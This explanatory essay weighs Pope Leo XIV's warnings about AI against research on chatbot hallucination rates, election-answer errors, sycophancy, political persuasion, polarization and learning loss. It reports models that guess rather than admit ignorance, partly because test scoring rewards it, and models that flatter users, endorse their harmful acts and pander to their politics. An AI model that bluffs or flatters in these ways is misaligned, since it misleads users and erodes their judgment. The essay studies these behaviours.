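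His claim that bubbles increase polarization has the least support. Nyhan and colleagues weakened people's Facebook bubbles without reducing their hostility. Piccardi and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that showed people more content from the other political side; one reduced polarization and the other increased it. The content of posts seems to matter more than which side they come from, so a platform could mix posts from left and right evenly and still make its users dislike each other.

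Had Leo written that feeds can increase polarization, with the caution he used about AI, the research would support him.

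## Why is it risky to treat AI as an omniscient friend?

A chatbot's wrong answers read just like its right ones, and people trust a chatbot more when it flatters them. In tests from October and November 2026, some leading models guessed on half or more of the factual questions they failed to answer correctly, while others rarely did. Relying on AI can still be sensible, because someone who always follows a chatbot that is usually right will do better than someone who works alone and is right less often, and will do better still by checking some of its answers. The evidence supports Leo's objection to "naive and unquestioning reliance", but not an objection to all reliance on AI.

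### A source of all knowledge

Leo XIV lists four things people take AI for: a source of all knowledge, an archive of every memory, an oracle for advice and a friend. In all four roles, a chatbot produces its answers by predicting text. A large language model calculates, from the text so far, how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

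During training, developers adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that it predicts human writing more accurately. The model learns many facts this way, because reliably completing a sentence like "The capital of Norway is" requires them. These facts are spread across the numbers rather than stored as entries the model can look up. It tends to reproduce facts that appeared often in its training text more reliably than facts that appeared once or twice.

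Developers then ask people to compare several answers to the same question, and train the model to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. This training does much to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, but it also rewards whatever raters like. Someone comparing two answers about medieval tax law may not know which is correct, and could easily prefer the clearer and more confident one.

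Later in the message, Leo complains of systems that "present statistical probability as knowledge". Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the local library closes on Fridays. The model might give "six" a probability of 95%, or it might give "six" 40% and "five" 35%. In both cases the most likely reply is that the library closes at six, and the person can't tell from the reply how probable that answer was. A librarian who was unsure would probably hesitate or go and check.

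Test scoring can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", even a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth making. A developer who tunes a model to do well on such tests will get one that guesses. But developers can also train a model to admit that it doesn't know, and some have gone much further with this than others.

### How often leading models guess

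Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience with factual questions on a broad range of topics. It takes away as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, and Artificial Analysis does not penalize a model for declining to answer. Under that rule, a guess is worth making only if it is more likely right than wrong. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

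hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions the model did not answer correctly

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, could not give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time instead of declining. This rate excludes the questions it got right, so it is not the share of all its answers that were false.

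In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the hallucination rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows roughly what these rates mean for 100 questions. Claude's figures are calculated from its hallucination rate and its overall score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

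| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

Claude got the most questions right, but the answers it gave were also the most likely to be wrong. Someone who checks answers might reasonably choose Claude because it gives more correct ones, but someone who believes whatever a chatbot tells them would be safer with Argon, which declined half the questions.

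Newer models do not always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate is 9 points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and Carbon's is 7 points higher than Argon's. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers among all models, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often.

These questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from the current version of the test if nearly all models answered them correctly, because they no longer distinguished between models. Chatbots will make far fewer errors on simple questions, such as how long to boil an egg, than the table suggests.

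### When the chatbot looks it up

Many chatbots can also search the web. The software turns the user's question into a search, fetches some pages and adds their text to the model's input. This helps with anything that has changed since the model was trained. But the model still writes its answer by predicting text, and it can rely on an outdated page or misinterpret an accurate one.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a good test of AI answers because voting rules are public, differ by state and change. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results of a study by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Its researchers entered common Google searches about 63 close races into seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about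 how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

Accuracy depended more on the service than on the question. On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors in the study. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. Gardner, who founded the nonprofit, argues that AI systems that can't get simple facts straight "should not be in the business of providing them".

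Across the whole study, the services gave about ten citations per answer. A list of sources makes an answer look checked, but someone still has to open the sources. Later in his message, Leo asks for much the same thing when he tells users to seek "external validation" of the sources AI provides.

Other tests of election answers produced different error rates, mainly because they counted different things. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a September study by a research group that tracks disinformation, found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English. More than half of the flawed answers were only incomplete or unclear, but 12% of all answers could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's Muse Spark model twice gave the election date as November 4, a day late. In May, researchers at Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the election answers from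 four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to how often voters would be misled, because it includes long answers with only one wrong detail.

### An archive of every memory

Leo's phrase could mean that people treat AI as a record of everything humanity has known, or of everything they have told it. A language model is a poor archive of human knowledge because it reconstructs what it learned instead of retrieving the original documents. If someone asks for a quotation from a little-known speech, the model may produce a sentence that the speaker could have said but didn't.

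The second sense depends mostly on the software around the model. A chat does not normally change the numbers inside a model, so the software has to resend the conversation to the model each time the user writes. The model can read only a limited amount at once, though the limit is often very large. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon's limit as one million tokens, which is more text than *War and Peace* contains.

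A chatbot can use something from last month's conversation only if its software saved it, either as a short note about the user or in a searchable store of old chats, and then finds it and gives it to the model. Suppose a woman mentions in March that she is allergic to penicillin, and in December she asks about an infection. If the software does not retrieve the earlier remark, the model will answer without considering the allergy, and she may assume that it did consider it. A note can also go out of date when someone changes jobs or gets divorced. A friend might forget these things too, but most people know that friends can forget.

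### How many people ask for advice and company

Many people use AI as an adviser, and a smaller number as a friend. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of Poles with AI friends.

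Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average. Gallup's researchers warn that they cannot tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives or something else explains the link. (Leo takes up emotional attachment to chatbots in the next part of his message.)

In the United States, 27% of adults who use the internet have used chatbots socially, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, which surveyed 1,000 of these users in May. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* adds that 31% of them consider their chatbot a friend and 53% turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people. So about one in twelve American adults who use the internet consider a chatbot a friend, and about one in seven ask one for advice on dealing with other people.

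Leo's terms "oracle" and "friend" therefore describe real habits. But the surveys are weak evidence of how common unquestioning reliance is, because they measure how many people ask chatbots for advice, and those people may also ask others or ignore the advice they get.

### Advice that flatters

Bad advice about whether to apologize to a friend is harder to notice than a wrong answer to a question about voting, because personal questions usually don't have an answer that someone can look up. The main danger with personal advice is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user.

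Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. A second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases. In a third set, users described potentially harmful acts, including deception and self-harm, and the models endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that clearly took a position.

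The researchers then ran two experiments to test how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read an AI response that either backed them or agreed with the readers who had found them at fault. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had set up one version of the model to flatter about as much as commercial chatbots did, and another not to flatter. The table shows how much the flattered participants differed from the others on seven-point scales.

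| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, which is the more realistic test, but a single conversation still made a noticeable difference. Participants' age, personality and attitude to AI hardly changed the result, so the risk is not limited to gullible people. A further analysis suggests that the effects arose partly because the flattering model's replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to include that person's point of view.

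Participants also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. This is a problem for developers who train on human ratings, because asking people which answer is better would tend to reward flattery that may be bad for them. Asking users what they wanted did produce calmer social media feeds than counting their reactions, though it also removed posts from political opponents.

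The experiments have some weaknesses. No group thought the conflict over without AI, so part of the gap may come from the other model making people humbler than they would have been alone. In the second experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The researchers asked people immediately afterward what they would do, but didn't track whether they ever apologized. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones may flatter more or less. Even so, the study is good evidence that people can't judge whether a chatbot's advice is sound by how satisfied they are with it.

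### Is it reasonable to follow a more accurate source?

One reply to Leo is that people have always relied on sources that know more than they do. Few patients check their doctor's reasoning, and most people don't think them naive for it. The political scientist Yamil Velez made a similar point about voters, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to ask "what is the alternative", since most people won't spend hours researching at a county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary web search over AI, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

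A simple example shows how far this reply goes. Suppose a person working alone gets 60 of 100 questions right and an AI system gets 90 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the results look like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Person wrong | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the person always follows the AI, they gain 36 correct answers and lose the 6 that they would have got right alone. They end up with 90 right instead of 60, so the reply is correct that following the more accurate source is better than ignoring it. But they would get at least 96 right if they used a reliable source to look up every question on which they and the AI disagreed.

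That would take more than 40 searches, and few people would bother. Suppose instead that they look something up only when they feel sure the AI is wrong, and that this happens 12 times and they are right in 5 of them. Those 12 searches would bring them to 95 correct answers. If they trusted their own judgment on those 12 questions instead of checking, they would gain 5 correct answers but lose 7 that the AI had got right, and finish with 88. That is fewer than the 90 they would get by never questioning the AI, so doubt is useful only when it leads someone to check.

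The value of checking also depends on what the user already knows. An election official would spot most of a chatbot's mistakes about local voting rules, while someone new to the state might spot none. If the person in the example knew nothing about the 10 questions the AI got wrong, they would lose no correct answers by following it, and their own doubts would not help them decide what to check.

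All of this assumes that people form their own view before they accept the AI's. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested what happens when people can skip that step. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberate thought. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), nearly 10,000 trials.

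Shaw and Nave adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give some wrong answers.

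People with the assistant did better than people working alone when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. The second result matters more for Leo's argument, because it means the assistant's mistakes made some participants lose correct answers they would have given on their own, like the 6 in the example. Those mistakes would have done little harm if participants had used the assistant only when they were stuck. Losing those answers is a clear sign of overreliance, because anyone can check a puzzle like the bat-and-ball one with a few seconds of arithmetic.

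However, the participants may have been reasonable to trust the assistant. They did not know that the researchers had rigged it, and today's chatbots rarely get such puzzles wrong. Someone who has seen a chatbot answer similar questions correctly many times has good reason to trust it on the next one. The experiments show that people often fail to catch planted errors, but they can't show how much this harms people in ordinary use, where errors on easy questions are much less common.

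As AI becomes more accurate, there is less reason to check its answers. If the AI in the example got 99 questions right, the person would still disagree with it about 40 times, but would be right less than once on average. It would then make sense to check mainly when a mistake would be serious or impossible to undo, as with a voting deadline or the dose of a medicine. Greater accuracy about facts helps less when someone asks whether to apologize after a quarrel, since the chatbot has only one side's account. Leo also worries that people who stop thinking for themselves will lose the ability to do so, and this concern would apply even to an AI that was never wrong.

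## Do chatbots make polarization worse or better?

Chatbots can make polarization worse or better. In experiments, chatbots that agreed with people made their political opinions more extreme, while chatbots that argued back made those opinions less extreme. Nobody has yet shown which effect is stronger in everyday use, where few conversations are about politics. The English text of Leo's message, but not the Italian, says that reliance on AI worsens the effects of social media feeds. That claim goes beyond the evidence, though it could still become true, because advertising gives companies a reason to build chatbots that agree with users.

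### Mirrors or experts

Leo XIV does not explain how a chatbot would deepen political division, but the next part of his message suggests an answer. He warns that people who replace relationships with AI systems create "a world of mirrors" and lose the chance to meet others, "who are always different from ourselves". He is writing about relationships, but the same could happen in politics. If a chatbot assures one user that rent control works and another that it doesn't, both will come away surer of themselves and less interested in each other's reasons.

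In March 2026 several writers predicted the opposite. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who argued that social media had moved power from experts to the masses and that large language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Williams built on Dylan Matthews, who had called the models an "epistemically converging" technology, one that brings people's sense of reality closer together. This is plausible because people of all political views ask the same few models, which were trained on far more scholarship than anyone's feed contains. Williams called his argument highly speculative, according to Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage*.

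An AI adviser might also divide people even if it doesn't simply echo them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents an economic model in which such advice can polarize and radicalize people. In the model, the distortion matters least when people's political preferences match what they already believe and most when the two conflict, as when someone wants lower taxes but suspects that cutting them would do harm.

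### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the mirror idea. In three experiments, 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. The researchers instructed some chatbots to validate the person's view and others to question it, while a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and thought them unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

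In the third experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), some chatbots gave facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the change in opinions, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. A developer could therefore make a chatbot less gushing without changing its political effect. For example, the chatbot might stop praising a supporter of gun control but still supply only the facts that favour gun control.

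These chatbots agreed because the researchers had told them to. *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok using invented users, is better evidence of what commercial products do. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, most strongly when the user was an extremist. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. But a reply can move toward an extremist's view and still be more moderate than that view, so the audit does not show that real users would end up further apart.

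### Arguing with conspiracy theorists

The best-known evidence for the opposite view is a 2024 study in which Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell sharply, which surprised researchers who had thought such people would not respond to evidence. To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the conversations with 2,193 Americans in two experiments, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026). In the first, they changed one feature at a time. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, starting at about 82 on average.

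| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the standard one. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 after one on an unrelated topic. A single message written for the individual participant lowered it by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation. Belief fell slightly more among people who trusted AI more, but it also fell among those with low trust. This is almost the opposite of what one would expect if people were deferring to an oracle or confiding in a friend.

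It is weaker evidence about polarization. Someone can stop believing that the moon landing was faked and still dislike the other party as much as before. Also, all the evidence on the moon landing points one way, whereas a chatbot can find facts for either side of an argument about immigration.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Two large studies published in late 2025 tested chatbots on ordinary political questions. One, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reported experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Opinions moved by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale when the models were told to use facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive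 as possible. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

Leo writes that chatbots are "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion" through personalized interaction. Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization by giving models details about the user, which increased persuasion by less than half a point. Making many factual claims increased it much more. One version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

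But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes presumably runs out of accurate ones. This is a reason to doubt that chatbots will spread expert opinion, because people who cannot check the claims may find the less accurate chatbot more convincing.

Accurate answers can also influence political opinion. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes an experiment with 1,912 people in which GPT-4o wrote summaries of little-known historical events with a liberal or conservative slant but no factual errors. The framing still affected readers' political views.

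The other study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections. The chatbots moved opposing voters by up to 3.9 points in the United States and about 10 in Canada and Poland, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Persuasion on this scale could swing an election without polarizing anyone, by bringing voters from one side over to the other. Chatbots that hardened both sides would make the country angrier without changing the result.

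### Warmth toward the other side

Most of these experiments measured only opinions, but a few chatbot studies have measured dislike, as the main feed experiments did. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that played a typical member of the other party. Afterward they rated that party's members 4.3 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, about twice the effect that Piccardi and colleagues got from moving hostile posts far down people's feeds for a week. However, the figure is the change in the same people's ratings from before to after the conversation, so some of them may have given the answer they thought was expected.

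*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomized trials, with 811 and 838 Americans, in which a chatbot built to moderate people's opinions did so, and the effects lasted at least a month. The chatbot did about as well as a written text or people paid to do the same job, though only the chatbot improved some measures of affective polarization. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*) also found, in two experiments with 1,035 participants, that a chatbot moderated people's most polarized views by arguing against them.

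Other researchers had chatbots break partisan expectations, for instance by playing a political opponent who agreed with the participant. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that this reduced polarization among 1,983 Americans, but that most of the effects faded within a month. Researchers designed the chatbot's behavior in all four studies, so the results show more about what a company could build than about what people now use.

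### Do today's chatbots pull people to the centre?

In the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tried to measure how unmodified chatbots affect people's political views. He found that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from extreme positions, with Grok nudging them toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left.

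His users were AI models playing people with opinions taken from survey data. James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist who attacked the method in UnHerd (2026), describes how Burn-Murdoch calculated the effect of a conversation:

new opinion = 0.8 × the user's opinion + 0.2 × the chatbot's reply

Suppose two users stand at 0 and 10 on a ten-point scale, and a chatbot gives both an answer at 4. The formula moves them to 0.8 and 8.8, so the gap shrinks by a fifth. That reduction comes from the assumed weight of 0.2, not from observed behavior. Rosen-Birch rightly objects that the *Science* study does not justify that weight, because the chatbots in the study were trying to persuade.

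The formula also can't reproduce Rathje and colleagues' finding that people became more extreme when a chatbot agreed with them. If a chatbot agrees with both users, the formula leaves them at 0 and 10. Rosen-Birch goes too far when he accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, because Burn-Murdoch writes that his result held after he allowed for it. Burn-Murdoch's findings are decent evidence that chatbots' replies are more moderate than the most partisan users' views, but poor evidence that the replies make those users more moderate.

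Partisans may also stop listening to chatbots. In an experiment with 2,144 people, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*) found that a chatbot was less able to correct misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. If one party's supporters come to see chatbots as biased toward the other party, chatbots will do the least to move those supporters toward the centre.

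### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The best field evidence on regular users comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

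The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The open conversation shifted support for a proposed payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. The covert argument shifted it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to prompt it. Those who did usually got only a passing mention, and people with more openings for the subject were no more persuaded.

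This is strong evidence against Leo's statement about covert persuasion, at least for a chatbot with altered instructions. A company could train a model specifically to persuade, which might work better. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to change easily, and they paid people to use the chatbot, so ordinary conditions would probably have produced even less persuasion.

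The experiment does not show whether chatbots polarize people, because every participant used one. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial of ordinary use to test whether chatbots moderate users' views or mirror them. So far, the evidence on both sides comes from short conversations that researchers arranged.

### Choosing posts and writing replies

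Social media feeds rank posts that people write for an audience, and an angry post can win its author followers and teach others to write the same way. Chatbot users have no such audience, because the chatbot writes its reply for one person. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analyzed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found that 3.9% were political. Even in those, people mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document. After news organizations called the 2024 election for Donald Trump, Americans' political messages to chatbots became more opinionated, emotional and extreme, while messages from other countries did not. Some of the emotion and extremity in these conversations therefore comes from outside events.

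Chatbot replies are private, so strangers usually can't correct a one-sided answer as they can a false post on X. A feed also shows people their real opponents, though often at their worst, whereas a chatbot can only describe them.

Chatbots still play a smaller part in politics than social media feeds do. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterms. In a May survey of registered voters reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 53% for social media. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Americans' conversations with Claude in late September, in which about 0.5% concerned elections and voting and about 5.75%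 concerned politics and social issues more broadly. Any effect chatbots have on polarization, for better or worse, is therefore probably small for now.

### Advertising and the wish to please

The strongest argument that this will change for the worse is commercial. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Northwestern University professors Brady and Finkel point out that the chatbots that reduced conspiracy beliefs did so because researchers had told them to challenge people. A company that makes its money from attention has little reason to do that. Brady and Finkel compare chatbots with Facebook, which began ranking posts by engagement in 2009 but, in their view, never set out to polarize anyone.

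OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and in February it began showing them to people on the free version. Within six weeks the ads were bringing in money at a rate of over $100 million a year, from more than 600 advertisers. Google told advertisers that it planned to put ads in Gemini in 2026, and Meta uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to target ads on its platforms. OpenAI has promised that ads "do not influence the answers". Brady and Finkel reply that the danger comes instead from the many small design decisions a company makes when it earns more from longer visits.

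They offer no evidence that any company has trained a chatbot to bring people back or keep them talking. There is better evidence of training chatbots to win users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. Companies also have reasons to avoid flattery and needlessly long conversations. Many customers pay by subscription or use chatbots for work, where flattery is of little use, and every extra reply uses computing power.

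Users' reactions may push companies toward chatbots that agree with people, even without ads. In the field experiment, people whose chatbot quietly argued against them were more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial safeguard against manipulation. But people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw no bias in a chatbot that agreed with them. So a company that tracks complaints and cancelled accounts would notice if its chatbot challenged people's politics, but might not notice if it made their views more extreme.

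## Does relying on AI weaken critical thinking?

People who let AI do a task for them tend to learn less from it, and in several experiments they did worse than others when they no longer had the AI. People who have AI explain things often learn as much as they would without it, and sometimes more. This fits Leo's warning fairly well, since he objects to evading the effort of thinking, not to using AI. But he writes that skills diminish "in the long run", and nobody has tested that properly. The trials lasted from a few minutes to a school year, and most measured whether people learned something new, not whether they lost skills they already had.

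### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorizing it. Studies of offloading to AI measure how well people do with the AI, how hard they think while using it, and what they can do afterward without it.

AI can improve someone's work while reducing how much they think and remember. A student who has a chatbot draft an essay may get a better mark but think less and remember little a week later. Another who asks it to explain a difficult passage may also get a better mark, but think just as hard and remember more. Leo's claim is about people's skills, so testing it requires measuring what they can do without AI.

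People usually perform better with AI, though less reliably than the AI's own ability would suggest. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Such results don't show whether the doctors' own reasoning got better or worse.

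### Thinking less while using AI

The most cited evidence on effort is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of how they used it. Workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025). The Decoder reports that people also put less effort into gathering information and solving problems, and more into checking the AI's answers and fitting them into their work.

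These reductions in effort are self-reported, as the paper's full title says, and people may misjudge how hard they thought. The survey did not test what anyone could do without AI, and it cannot show whether trusting AI makes people think less or whether people trust it mainly with tasks that need little thought.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT, measured effort more directly by recording the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Activity in different parts of the brain was least closely linked among the ChatGPT users. According to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford SCALE research review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others.

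Neither result is surprising. People have less reason to remember a sentence they pasted in than one they composed, and lower brain activity during a task does not mean the brain is damaged. Kosmyna and colleagues made a stronger claim about "cognitive debt", because ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. But only 18 people took part in that last session, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), and some of them had not used ChatGPT in the earlier sessions. In a published reply, *Comment on*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticize the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the results and a lack of transparency, and question whether other researchers could reproduce the analysis.

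A less famous experiment fits Leo's concern better because it measured the quality of people's reasoning. Stadler and colleagues (2024), whose study Walker and colleagues summarize, gave 91 university students 20 minutes to research a scientific question with either ChatGPT or Google and write recommendations. The ChatGPT users found the task less demanding but produced weaker reasoning and arguments.

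Outside the laboratory, students seem to spend less time on work that AI can do for them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program used by millions of students. The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which a student has to solve by moving parts of a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. The researchers found no such change in supervised placement tests, which suggests that students had not simply become faster at word problems.

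### What people can do without it

The best-known trial of unaided ability took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 students over four 90-minute sessions. Some students had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints without revealing the answer, and the rest had no AI.

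KQED reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with no AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more problems and did about as well on the test as those with no AI. The hints therefore prevented the harm but didn't help students learn more. Students who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

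This is strong evidence that a chatbot can hinder learning, though it comes from one school and a model that is now old. Leo writes of skills diminishing, but the study does not show that anyone got worse at maths. The students with the ordinary chatbot learned less than they would have by practising alone.

A newer experiment found a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test right afterward, which everyone took without AI, students who had been allowed to use AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

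The two trials' results may differ partly because of what students did with the time AI saved them. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, and students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. Students working on their own can stop sooner. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025), also in the Stanford review, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. But time can't be the whole explanation, because the sessions in the Turkish trial also had a fixed length.

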